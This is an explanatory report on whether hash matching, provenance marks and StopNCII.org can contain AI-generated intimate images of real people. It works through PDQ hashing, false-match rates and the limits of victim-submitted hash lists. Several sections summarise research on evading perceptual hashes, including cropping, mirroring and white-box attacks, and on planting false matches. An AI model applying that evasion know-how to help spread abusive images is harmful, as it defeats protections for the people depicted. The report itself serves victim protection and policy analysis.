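# Can hash matching and provenance tools contain AI-generated intimate images of real people?

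## How AI-made intimate images spread, and what the tools are meant to do

An AI-made intimate image is a nude or sexual picture or video of a real, identifiable person, generated or altered with artificial intelligence without that person's consent. Newspapers tend to call it deepfake pornography, but many researchers and campaigners avoid the phrase because "pornography" suggests that the person agreed to take part. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its account in December 2017, when Reddit users used a face-swap model to make dozens of nude pictures of famous women. Making such images took some skill then, but now it takes only one photograph and a few minutes.

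If the person shown is under eighteen, the picture counts as child sexual abuse material, and stricter laws apply. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that some definitions of that material also cover a wholly invented child, whereas the adult offences require a real, identifiable person.

Websites and lawmakers already had ways of dealing with real intimate photographs posted without consent. Hash matching compares an uploaded file's fingerprint with those of known abusive files. Removal laws require a site to delete a picture after a complaint. Provenance marks, a more recent addition, record where a file came from. All of these now have to work for AI-generated images too.

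### How common it is

The newest figure for adults comes from a survey of more than 7,200 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had experienced at least one form of the abuse since turning 18, meaning that someone had made an intimate image of them with AI, shared one, or threatened to release one. An earlier survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found a share of 2.2%, but it covered only the making of images.

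Men in the RMIT survey reported the abuse more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), but most other evidence suggests that women are targeted more often. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Threats may explain part of the discrepancy. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, reports that 94% of the people who contacted that British helpline about sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) were men, while women appeared in 98.9% of the images the helpline asked sites to remove.

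Based on children's reports in household surveys in 11 countries, UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children aged 12 to 17 had pictures of them turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

Survey estimates are not reliable to the decimal point. Two 2026 surveys, both presented as nationally representative, asked American teenagers whether they had made sexual images with AI. Fowler, in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, reports that 8% of 1,314 had. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found that 55.3% of 557 had. Differences in wording can hardly explain a sevenfold gap. The adult surveys support little more than a rough estimate of a few people in every hundred.

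### From a public photo to a search result

Suppose a company puts a portrait of one of its engineers on its website, and a former colleague saves it. The case is invented, but the steps are ordinary. So far, none of the tools has anything to act on.

He then needs a generator. The easiest is an undressing app, which is a site, bot or app sold to turn a clothed photo into a nude or sexual one. It may use inpainting, in which a model repaints only part of a photo, here the clothes, or it may swap her face onto another body. If he has several photos of her, he can also train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts a general image model to her likeness. Mai and colleagues note that a few images and consumer hardware are enough for that.

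A rule for model providers, meaning whoever trains, releases or runs the AI model, would apply when an image is generated. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can see the request, refuse it, or block the output. But anyone can download an open-weight model's files, alter them and run them at home. Mai and colleagues explain that the developer can't see what happens to the model after it is downloaded.

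The provenance mark also has to be added at this stage. It may be Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file under the open C2PA standard that lists how the file was made and edited, or an invisible watermark, a machine-readable signal that the generator embeds in the pixels. Neither prevents anything on its own. A mark can later help a website recognise that a picture came from a generator, but a generated nude of a consenting adult or of no real person would carry the same mark.

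A man who makes one of these images may never post it in public. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* reports interviews with ten perpetrators, all of whom had both made and shared images. They most often shared them by direct message, whether to the woman herself, to her friends or family, or to their own friends in a private group chat. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, does not ask for hash matching in private messages. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) limit the measure to content that users communicate publicly.

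If he posts it publicly, he needs a host, which is a service where users post or find pictures, such as a social network, pornography site or search engine. The host can compare his upload with a hash list before anyone else sees it. This helps with a first post only if someone has already added that particular picture to the list.

Strangers then save the picture, crop it, caption it and post it elsewhere. General pornography sites made up 26.8% of the locations that Mortimer recorded for shared intimate images of all kinds, and private channels made up 19.6%. A hash list is most useful at this stage, because the picture now exists and someone may have reported it. The engineer can also send removal requests, but only for copies that she or someone helping her has already found. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, one speaker describes traumatised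 women who have to search for images of themselves before an investigation starts.

Search engines are the last stage of the spread, and their results can outlast the website. More than a month after a large deepfake-hosting domain was seized, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google. A search engine can remove such results, on request or through its own hash matching, but this doesn't delete the file from wherever it is stored.

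Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the older way of making and spreading these images as four steps: get a tool, get a source photo, generate the image in private, and distribute it somewhere else. Each step took the abuser some effort, and the gap between making and posting the image gave a host a chance to check the file. A generator that replies in public inside a social network, as Grok does on X, closes that gap.

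### Two kinds of fingerprint

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. A *cryptographic hash* changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. If someone saves the picture again at a slightly lower quality, the hash no longer matches. A *perceptual hash* stays nearly the same when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits the picture.

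Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) illustrates perceptual hashing with a simple example. The algorithm converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. It then assigns 1 to each square brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 to each darker one. The resulting string of 25 bits roughly records where the picture is light and dark, and it hardly changes when the picture is recompressed.

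To compare two such strings, the host counts the bits that differ. The match threshold is the largest number of differing bits at which the two still count as the same picture. Write *H(x)* for the hash of an upload *x*, *L* for the list, *d* for the number of differing bits and *t* for the threshold. The host flags the upload if

*d(H(x), h) ≤ t* for at least one hash *h* in *L*.

A higher *t* catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more harmless pictures that happen to have a similar pattern. A flagged harmless picture is a false positive, and a missed abusive one is a false negative. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive items that the system flags. A host that tunes for recall flags more harmless pictures, so Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more human checking in that case.

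For generated pictures, the most important fact about a perceptual hash is that it describes the whole image and does not identify who is in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of one hamburger should not match, while two very similar photos of different hamburgers might. Similarly, a host with the engineer's hash on a list can find that picture again, but cannot use the hash to find different pictures of her.

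### One original, many copies

A camera produces a limited number of files. If a man posts intimate photos that a former girlfriend sent him, she probably still has the originals, and whatever turns up later is a copy of one of them. Once a tool has fingerprinted the originals, it only has to recognise copies. The number of images is also manageable. According to Mortimer, the helpline reported an average of 10.9 images per woman for removal in 2025.

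British rules are based on this model. Ofcom asks for a list with hashes of "a significant number of original items of content". In June 2026, the UK government described the aim as preventing "the re-uploading and circulation of known" images (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The model never fitted every case. Of the women who contacted the helpline, 7% disclosed that someone had made the images without their knowledge or consent, for instance with a hidden camera. With AI-generated images, that exception becomes normal. The engineer never had the nude picture. Her former colleague generated it, perhaps for his own use or to impress friends. SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, says in *Responding to AI misuse and “Undressing” Images on Social Media* that people in her position often do not realise such images exist.

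There is no longer a fixed set of original images. Someone can run the same portrait through a generator again with a different pose, room or body, and each output is a new original. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* raises this problem with the British measure: hash matching works on material that someone has already flagged, while generators produce varied new content at scale.

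How close a new output's hash is to an old one's depends on the edit. Two versions that differ only in the repainted clothing may have similar enough patterns of light and dark to match. Versions with different poses and backgrounds should not match, if the hash works as Ofcom describes.

Hash lists are still useful when a particular AI-generated image becomes popular. People copy it as they would a photograph, and a host can catch those copies in the same way.

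### The chain that hash matching needs

For a host to block an upload by hash matching, someone who wants to stop the picture must have a copy, its hash must be on a list, the host must check that list, and the hash must still match after any edits to the picture.

Each of these links can be fairly likely to hold even when the whole chain is not. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each percentage is the chance that a link holds if the links above it have held.

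| Link | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone who wants to stop the picture has it | 70% | 70% |
| Its hash gets onto a list | 80% | 56% |
| The host checks that list | 70% | 39% |
| The match survives editing | 90% | 35% |

The host therefore blocks about one upload in three. A perfect fingerprint algorithm would raise the last link to 100% but the total to only 39%. If instead the first link drops to 10%, because the woman has seen one of ten versions or does not know that any exist, the total falls to about 5%.

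There is particular reason to worry about that first link. Very few of the 4,390 people who contacted the helpline directly in 2025 did so about generated pictures. Mortimer counts 63 reports of shared synthetic images that year, but warns that the figure is unlikely to reflect reality because the people depicted often don't know about the images. Blackmail is a partial exception, because the blackmailer may well send the victim the picture as proof. The victim can then use StopNCII.org, which computes the hash on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating companies.

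The other steps can also fail. A hash gets onto a list only if the person pictured knows the list exists or a moderator adds the hash. Ofcom's code counts a hash as verified if someone confirmed, when it was added, that the source picture was intimate image abuse. An unverified hash calls for a closer look at its first match. Ofcom (2026) gave online platforms until 30 September 2026 to put hash matching in place or prove that an alternative works equally well, but this does little about sites abroad that ignore British regulators.

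Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the man uploads the picture to five hosts. The first two links concern the picture, so they hold or fail for all five hosts at once, and the chance that both hold is 56%. If we treat the last two links as independent from host to host, the chance that both hold at any one host is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The chance that all five hosts block the picture is then 0.56 × 0.63⁵, or about 6%, though on average they still block 35% of the uploads.

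### What "contain" can mean

Those last two figures describe the same system, and whether it has contained the picture depends on what one asks of it.

*Stopping creation* means that the nude picture of the engineer is never made. Hash lists, removal requests and provenance marks cannot prevent that. Prevention requires a model that blocks the request, an app that is no longer on sale, or a criminal law that deters the man. England and Wales have had such a law since February 2026, when it became an offence to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent.

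*Stopping the first post* means preventing someone who has the image from making it public. A hash list can do this if the person depicted has a copy and lists its hash before the image is posted, as in some blackmail cases. Otherwise, the hosting site has to recognise an abusive image that nobody has listed, which is a separate task from hash matching.

*Stopping the spread* means that copies disappear or reach fewer people. The tools for real photographs do this best, and even partial success helps the woman depicted. But this happens only after sharing has begun, and it cannot undo a message already sent to her colleagues.

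Official bodies switch between these meanings. Early in 2026 Ofcom wrote of technology to "block illegal intimate images at source". For hash matching, the "source" can only be the point of upload, after the image has been made. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published that May, describes the more modest aim of detecting the abuse and reducing its spread. UNICEF asks for more, calling for safeguards in the models themselves and for companies to prevent images from circulating instead of removing them after the harm.

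American law has so far mostly punished individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on AI-made intimate images, from 44 states, and found five that explicitly target technology companies or tools. Two of the five, in California and New York, cover the platforms and websites where the images appear but not the tools that make them.

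## The PDQ fingerprint: how it matches pictures, what it misses and what it wrongly flags

Of the perceptual hashes a host can use to check uploads against a hash list, PDQ is the easiest for outsiders to examine. Meta, then called Facebook, developed it to find child sexual abuse material and released the code in 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company's engineers wrote PDQ from scratch but took many of the ideas from pHash, an older public algorithm.

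The same studies also include two other algorithms, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Microsoft and Dartmouth College built PhotoDNA in 2009 and that companies must sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it. PDQ and PhotoDNA follow fixed rules that people wrote, while Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, computes its hash with a neural network that has learned from example pictures what to compare.

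### From picture to 256 bits

The documentation for one public version of PDQ, on pkg.go.dev, lists five steps. The program first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts the colours to shades of grey. It then blurs the picture and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. In a full-length picture of a standing woman, her head is now about eight squares high.

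The fourth step is a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. For example, one wave is bright on the left and dark on the right, and another alternates several times from top to bottom. Each wave has a coefficient, a number that measures how strongly the pattern appears in the picture. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of coefficients, 256 in all, for the broadest waves. It throws away the rest, which describe fine detail such as skin texture and compression noise.

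In the last step the program finds the median of the 256 coefficients and turns each one into a bit. If *cᵢ* is a coefficient and *m* is the median, then

*bᵢ* = 1 if *cᵢ* > *m*, and 0 otherwise.

The hash is the string of these 256 bits, about half of which are ones. It is a very rough description of the picture, but *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows how to reconstruct images from it. PDQ also computes a quality score from the changes in brightness across the picture, because an almost blank picture produces a hash that is mostly noise.

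Meta recommends treating two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer (12% of the bits), as quoted on pkg.go.dev. Hosts can choose a different match threshold, and several of the studies below use much higher ones.

A toy version shows how the arithmetic behaves. Take a picture with only four pixels, in a row, with brightness 10, 8, 3 and 1. In place of cosine waves, use four simple patterns of plus and minus signs:

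- all four pixels added together (+ + + +)
- the left half minus the right half (+ + − −)
- the ends minus the middle (+ − − +)
- alternating pixels (+ − + −)

The second pattern gives 10 + 8 − 3 − 1 = 14. The four coefficients are 22, 14, 0 and 4. Their median is 9, so the hash is 1100. The table shows the same calculation for three other pictures.

| Picture | Pixels | Coefficients | Median | Hash |
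|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Original | 10, 8, 3, 1 | 22, 14, 0, 4 | 9 | 1100 |
| Recompressed copy | 9, 8, 4, 1 | 22, 12, −2, 4 | 8 | 1100 |
| Mirrored copy | 1, 3, 8, 10 | 22, −14, 0, −4 | −2 | 1010 |
| A different picture | 3, 10, 1, 8 | 22, 4, 0, −14 | 2 | 1100 |

Recompression changed two coefficients, but neither crossed the median, so the hash stayed the same. Mirroring reversed the sign of the second and fourth coefficients and changed half of the bits, which puts the mirrored copy's hash as far from the original's as a random picture's would be. The bottom row is a false positive. Its pixels go dark, bright, dark, bright, which looks nothing like the original, but the hash is identical. Accidental matches like this are common with four bits, since only six hashes have two ones and two zeros, but they should be very rare with 256 bits.

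### Ordinary edits

PDQ is more fragile than the usual description of a perceptual hash suggests. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, edited 250,000 Flickr photographs in seven ways that need no special skill and measured how much each hash changed. The table gives their averages for PDQ, converted to bits.

| Edit | Average number of bits changed, out of 256 |
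|---|---:|
| Recompression to 30% JPEG quality | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in the bottom right corner | 26 |
| Crop of 5% from each edge | 83 |
| Black border 30 pixels wide | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

At a threshold of 31, a host would catch almost every recompressed copy but miss almost every cropped one, even though the crop leaves 81% of the picture. The distances for cropped copies had a standard deviation of 14 bits, which puts 31 far into the lower tail. Watermarks are a borderline case. Half of the watermarked copies in this experiment differed from the original by about 24 bits or more, which leaves little room for further edits before the host misses the match, although Ofcom's overview lists small logos and watermarks among the everyday edits that perceptual hashes handle very well.

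So a stranger who saves the engineer's picture, trims the edges and reposts it will probably get past a PDQ check, even without meaning to. Screenshots have much the same effect because they often crop a picture or add a frame around it.

Some of these misses are easy to fix. A host can also hash each upload's mirror image, and McKeown and Buchanan suggest processing bordered pictures before hashing them. Cropping is harder to undo because the host doesn't know what the missing edges looked like. A different hash may help more, since the same 5% crop changed an average of only 6% of NeuralHash's bits, against 33% of PDQ's. McKeown and Buchanan suggest that learned hashes may hold up better when ordinary users edit pictures. They hold up much worse against an attacker who knows how the hash works.

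### How often unrelated pictures match

Suppose that every bit of a hash were the result of a fair coin toss. Two such hashes would differ at each position with probability ½. The number of differing bits would then have a mean of 256 × ½ = 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold of 31 is 97 bits below the mean, or about twelve standard deviations. Adding up the exact probabilities gives

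*P*(*d* ≤ 31) = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸,

where C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. A host that checked a billion uploads against a list of a million hashes would make 10¹⁵ comparisons. It would expect 8 × 10⁻²³ false matches, which in practice means none, ever.

Real pictures vary less than coin tosses do. Skies are usually brighter than the ground, and portraits usually show a lit figure in the middle of a plain background. Pictures with the same broad layout share many strong waves, and therefore many bits.

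This hardly matters for a typical pair of pictures. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photographs. The average PDQ distance was exactly half of the bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, which is almost what coin tosses would give. But false positives come from the pairs with the smallest distances, and the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, far fewer than coin tosses would produce.

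That pair may be a correct match. McKeown and Buchanan removed only exact duplicate files from the collection, so the two pictures could be two sizes of one photograph, or two shots of one scene taken a second apart. They also applied each of the seven edits to 250,000 photographs and compared random pairs within each group. In those additional 87.5 million comparisons, no pair came within 31 bits.

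Adding the same border or watermark to unrelated pictures makes their fingerprints more alike. When the pictures were recompressed, cropped, mirrored, enlarged or reduced to thumbnails, the closest pair in each set was between 64 and 76 bits apart. The closest pair was 54 bits apart when every picture had the same border, and 52 when every picture had the same watermark. A threshold of 31 would still keep these pairs from matching, but the higher thresholds that a host would need to catch cropped copies would produce false matches.

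A random sample of Flickr is also an easy test of whether PDQ wrongly flags lawful intimate pictures. Many images on a list of intimate images show people in similar poses, filling similar parts of the frame, as do lawful pictures on a pornography site. A consenting performer's picture is therefore probably closer to some hash on the list than a photograph of a harbour is. The Flickr figures may understate how often PDQ would flag such performers' pictures, but McKeown and Buchanan did not test this.

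### False alarms in a billion uploads

Published false positive rates come in two units that are easy to confuse. One is the chance that two unrelated pictures match each other. The other is the chance that an upload matches anything on a whole list. If *p* is the rate per comparison and the list has *n* hashes, the share of harmless uploads that the host flags is roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

provided that the comparisons are independent.

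*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes built on neural networks and reported how often unrelated pairs of pictures matched. HybridHash matched 0.1% of these pairs, which means about a thousand false matches for every upload checked against a list of a million hashes. NeuralHash scored 0.0%, but Sun and colleagues round to one decimal place, so the true rate could be anything below 0.05%. That could still mean hundreds of false matches per upload.

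A team at Imperial College London (2022) instead measured false flags as a share of uploads. They took the winning entry in Facebook's 2021 contest for recognising copied images and set three thresholds. The strictest would falsely flag 1% of uploads when checking them against a list of a million pictures, a rate they call typical for a real system. They chose the rate and worked out the threshold from it, so the 1% doesn't show how well PDQ or any other deployed system performs.

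The next table converts these figures into false alarms for a billion harmless uploads and a list of a million hashes.

| Basis | Rate | Unit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---:|
| PDQ at 31 bits, treating hashes as coin tosses | 8 × 10⁻³⁸ | Per comparison | None |
| PDQ at 31 bits, if the closest pair that McKeown and Buchanan found was a true accident and the only one | 1 in 50 million | Per comparison | About 20 million |
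| NeuralHash, from Sun and colleagues | Below 0.05% | Per comparison | Between none and a billion |
| Contest-winning hash, from Imperial College London | 1% | Per upload | 10 million |

The estimated range of false alarms for PDQ, from none to 20 million, is too wide to be useful to a host. The higher figure is based on a single pair that may not be a false match, and the true number is probably far lower. But even finding no false matches among 87.5 million edited pairs can't rule out a rate of around one in 30 million, which would produce more than 30 million false alarms. McKeown and Buchanan made 50 million comparisons, which covers about one in ten thousand of the 500 billion possible pairs among the million photographs. A host would learn more from running its own uploads against its actual list and having people check the matches.

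McKeown and Buchanan give no figure for PhotoDNA. They left it out because Microsoft controls access to it, and they asked those who have access to publish their own tests. Ofcom's overview does show an accidental match for NeuralHash, reproducing two unrelated, unaltered photographs that have the same hash.

False alarms matter more when illegal uploads are rare. The Imperial team assumed that one picture in 10,000 is illegal, or 100,000 in a billion uploads. If the system caught them all but also flagged 10 million harmless pictures, its precision would be about 1%, and moderators would check a hundred harmless pictures for each illegal one. How much of that checking a host must do depends partly on the law, and Britain's hash-matching code addresses this.

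Raising PDQ's threshold enough to catch many cropped copies would also flag many unrelated pictures. The average crop changes 83 bits of the hash, so a threshold of 85 would catch roughly half of cropped copies. If each bit of a hash were an independent coin toss, checking uploads against a list of a million hashes at that threshold would falsely flag 4% of them, or 40 million in a billion. A threshold of 90 would falsely flag 69%. A threshold of 70 would falsely flag only about 130 uploads in a billion, but few cropped copies would match. Real pictures would produce more false matches than these estimates at every threshold.

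### Deliberate evasion

Someone who knows that a host uses hash matching can try to change a picture so that its hash no longer matches but people see no difference. Researchers call an attacker *white-box* if they know how the algorithm works, including the threshold, and *black-box* if they can only feed pictures in and look at the hashes that come out.

The worst result for PDQ comes from *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2021), in which every attack on PDQ succeeded at thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits. The attacks changed each picture's hash by more than Meta's recommended threshold of 31 bits, so that setting would have missed all of these pictures. The Imperial follow-up used the same kind of attack on the contest-winning hash, with the same outcome.

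*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, by Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They found PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA "notably" robust, and argued that earlier critics had given their attackers unrealistic freedom. Their own PhotoDNA figures, shown in the table, fit that conclusion badly. The rate for Prokos and colleagues is the one Madden and colleagues quote.

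| Study | Hash | Pictures tested | Attacker | Share that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ | From a set of over a million | Black-box | 100% |
| Imperial College London | Contest winner | 100 | Black-box | 100% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 30 | Black-box | 90% |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | 100 | Black-box, few tries | At most 1% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | 100 | Black-box, few tries | At most 28% |
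| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 100 | Black-box, few tries | At most 92% |
| Sun and colleagues | NeuralHash | Three image collections | Black-box | 35.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | NeuralHash | Three image collections | White-box | 100% |

Madden and colleagues also credit Struppek and colleagues (2022) with the first demonstration that a white-box attacker could defeat NeuralHash. Sun and colleagues' 100% result is consistent with that. Across their eight learned hashes, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average and black-box attacks 20.6%, so knowing the algorithm helps an attacker a great deal.

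For PDQ, the gap between 100% and 1% is mostly due to the studies defining an attack differently. Madden and colleagues allowed a few thousand tries per picture, while the earlier PDQ work allowed millions. They also limited how much the picture could visibly change. They report that the earlier PDQ result falls to 73% once that limit applies.

The limit on visible change seems fair, since a badly distorted picture is less useful to the man who wants to post it. The limit on tries is harder to defend for PDQ. Madden and colleagues justify their black-box setting by the secrecy of commercial algorithms, which is reasonable for PhotoDNA. But PDQ's code is public, so anyone can compute as many PDQ hashes as they like on a home computer without any host noticing. Hash lists are usually secret, and Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, give preventing evasion as one reason. That secrecy doesn't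 help much here either, because the attacker already has the picture and can compute the hash he needs to get away from.

Madden and colleagues counted an evasion as successful only if it changed more than 30% of the hash's bits, which for PDQ means at least 77. A host that follows Meta's advice stops matching a picture once 32 bits differ. Evading such a host is therefore much easier than the task behind their 1% figure, so that figure doesn't show that the host is safe. Jain and colleagues also required large changes to the hash, but their attacks succeeded anyway, which makes their result stronger.

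PDQ at its recommended threshold probably can't stop someone with technical skill and patience. It is less clear how many people who post intimate images fit that description. Ofcom's overview notes that there is little evidence of these attacks working at scale outside the laboratory. Someone who wants to repost a picture and finds that cropping it prevents a match has no reason to learn a harder method.

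Two of the studies also propose defences. In one, Madden and colleagues flip a random tenth of the hash bits to confuse an attacker who uses each hash to guide the next edit. This cut the success rate of their most effective attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. In PDQ, a tenth of the bits is about 26, so the flips would use up most of the 31 bits by which matching hashes may differ, before anyone had edited the picture.

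Sun and colleagues' defence, DualShield, has two parts. When a picture comes in, the host compares many slightly noisy versions of it with the listed picture and uses the majority result. The publisher of the original also makes an invisible change to it before release, to make later copies easier to recognise. Together these cut white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8% on average, and black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%.

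The second part can't work for intimate images made without consent, because the abuser is the first person to release the picture. With the noisy comparisons alone, white-box attacks still succeeded 43.8% of the time and black-box attacks 18.0%. Those comparisons also need the listed picture itself, because the host adds fresh noise to it each time, so they could not work as designed with a list that holds only hashes. With DualShield, one of the hashes, SSCD, also missed 23.6% of cropped, rotated and otherwise edited copies, up from 0.5%.

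A robustness score can mislead unless it is read alongside the rate of false matches. In one of Sun and colleagues' results, a specially trained imitation of PDQ used with DualShield let no attacks through, but it also matched 100% of unrelated pairs, which is equivalent to flagging every upload.

### Planted matches

An attacker can also alter a harmless picture until it matches a hash on the list, perhaps to get a political opponent's campaign picture blocked or to overwhelm moderators with false alarms. Prokos and colleagues produced such pictures for both PhotoDNA and PDQ, and found PDQ somewhat harder to fool.

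A stricter threshold makes it harder to plant a match but easier to evade one. The two PDQ pairs they print are 86 and 38 bits apart, so neither would match at a threshold of 31. According to Madden and colleagues, all of Prokos and colleagues' PDQ attempts succeeded when fewer than 30% of the bits had to differ for a match, though with heavy distortion. When Madden and colleagues required a difference of less than 10%, or at most 25 bits, none of their own attacks succeeded on any of the three algorithms.

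For a public social network, planted matches are mainly a nuisance, because the host can see the picture and a moderator who looks at it will clear it. Prokos and colleagues were more worried about encrypted messaging, where a false match could expose a private picture that the company otherwise couldn't see. Someone could cause trouble more easily, without attacking the algorithm, by submitting the hash of a harmless picture to a list that nobody verifies.

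### A second picture from the same photo

In all of these experiments, someone alters a listed picture. The engineer's former colleague can instead generate a new picture from the same portrait, which is not evasion as the researchers use the term.

The old hash could still catch the new picture if the two are close enough, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of that distance, or of the distance between a clothed photo and its undressed version. Sun and colleagues included pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, but compared each one with edited copies of itself, not a second picture from the same prompt, so PDQ seems untested for the case that matters most here.

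Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a diagram from Meta's PDQ document that sorts matching methods by how deeply they analyse a picture. PDQ and PhotoDNA are among the "syntactic" methods, which compare patterns of light and dark. "Semantic" methods, at the far end of the scale, recognise what a picture shows. If the second output has a new pose and a new room, almost all of the broad waves change, so the PDQ distance should be somewhere near the 128 bits of two unrelated pictures.

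Inpainting is less clear-cut, because the room, the lighting and the outline of the body stay the same. The nearest evidence is the watermark experiment, in which a logo a tenth of the picture's height (or 40 pixels, if that was more) changed the hash by 26 bits on average. Clothes usually cover a much larger area, so replacing them could change more bits. But skin may be about as bright as a pale shirt, in which case few bits would change. Two undressed versions of one portrait probably have hashes closer to each other than to the hash of the clothed original, since both have skin in the same places. A listed hash might therefore catch some of the variants that an undressing app makes from a single photo.

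Suppose the undressed picture is within 31 bits of the portrait on the company website. Once the undressed picture's hash is on a list, the host will also flag the portrait, including when the engineer posts it herself. A moderator would see the mistake at once, but a system that removes matches automatically would take the portrait down.

Face swaps raise the same problem for someone else. If the man pastes the engineer's face onto a picture of a pornographic performer, nearly all the light and dark areas still come from the performer's picture. The hashes of the two pictures may well match, so a list meant to protect the engineer would also block a lawful picture that the performer agreed to publish. But if other men have pasted other women's faces onto the same picture, one listed hash might find those fakes too.

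Researchers could test this fairly cheaply without making any nude pictures. They could photograph a few hundred volunteers, have a generator repaint each person's jacket ten times, and count how many of the edited pictures have PDQ hashes within 31 bits of the original's. They could repeat the test with new poses and with swapped faces.

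## StopNCII.org: hash lists built by the people depicted

Hash matching needs a list of hashes, and the main shared list for intimate images of adults is StopNCII.org (NCII is short for non-consensual intimate images). SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, launched it in December 2021. Meta helped build the service, according to its *Supporters* page, and still provides money and technical help. The people in the pictures supply the hashes themselves, and SWGfL never sees the pictures.

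### One case from start to finish

Suppose the engineer's former colleague sends her the nude picture he generated and threatens to post it. She can open a case if she meets the five conditions on the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. She must be the person in the picture, be over 18 now, have been at least 18 when it was taken, and still have the picture. The picture must also show her nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act. A generated picture was never taken, so it is unclear how she should answer the question about her age at the time if he made it from a photo of her at seventeen.

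The person depicted selects the file, and their own device computes the hash without uploading the file. According to the service's *FAQ*, photos get PDQ or PhotoDNA hashes, while videos get MD5, a cryptographic hash, so a trimmed or recompressed video won't match. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, advises people to hash every version of a video they have in *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), the record of a hearing held by the British parliament's Women and Equalities Committee.

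If she has only a screenshot, she can hash that, but the FAQ advises her to remove any border without cutting into the picture. With PDQ, a border or a small crop usually changes far more bits of the hash than Meta's threshold allows. A badly cropped screenshot could therefore produce a hash that never matches the real file, and she would have no way of knowing.

StopNCII.org gives the user a case number and a PIN, and she doesn't have to enter a name or email address. If she loses the number or the PIN, SWGfL can't recover it, and she can no longer withdraw her hashes. Even if she withdraws them, companies that already received them may keep using them.

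SWGfL then shares the hash with its partner companies. When someone uploads a matching picture, the partner puts it through its usual moderation, which may be automatic or involve a person. If the partner judges the picture to be intimate image abuse, it tags the hash. Wright explained that the tag shows the other partners that the hash is now verified and lets SWGfL count how often the system has worked.

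All of this protects her only on the partners' services. StopNCII.org had 12 partners in November 2024 and 15 by the autumn of 2025, and three more, including Bluesky, joined that November. Wright told the committee that there should be thousands of partners, and the helpline has sent removal requests to more than a thousand sites. Engineering work doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, needed about 80 hours to start matching and four or five hours a month after that. Wright thought companies put the work off because no regulator required it. That has changed in Britain, where Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain hosts use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's.

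### Which pictures people can hash

StopNCII.org accepts AI-made images, although some press reports say it doesn't. According to its FAQ, people can hash a deepfake that shows them nude or semi-nude, as long as they have access to it. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that the service doesn't distinguish between synthetic and genuine images. SWGfL's 2026 *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* also lists AI-generated deepfakes among the images people can hash.

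SWGfL never sees the pictures, so it can't count how many are AI-generated. Its totals therefore can't show how well the list works against AI-generated images.

Only the person depicted may submit a hash. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works badly for AI-made images because the person depicted may not have the file. If a colleague receives the picture of the engineer in a group chat, he isn't allowed to hash it himself. He would have to tell her about it and send it to her so that she could.

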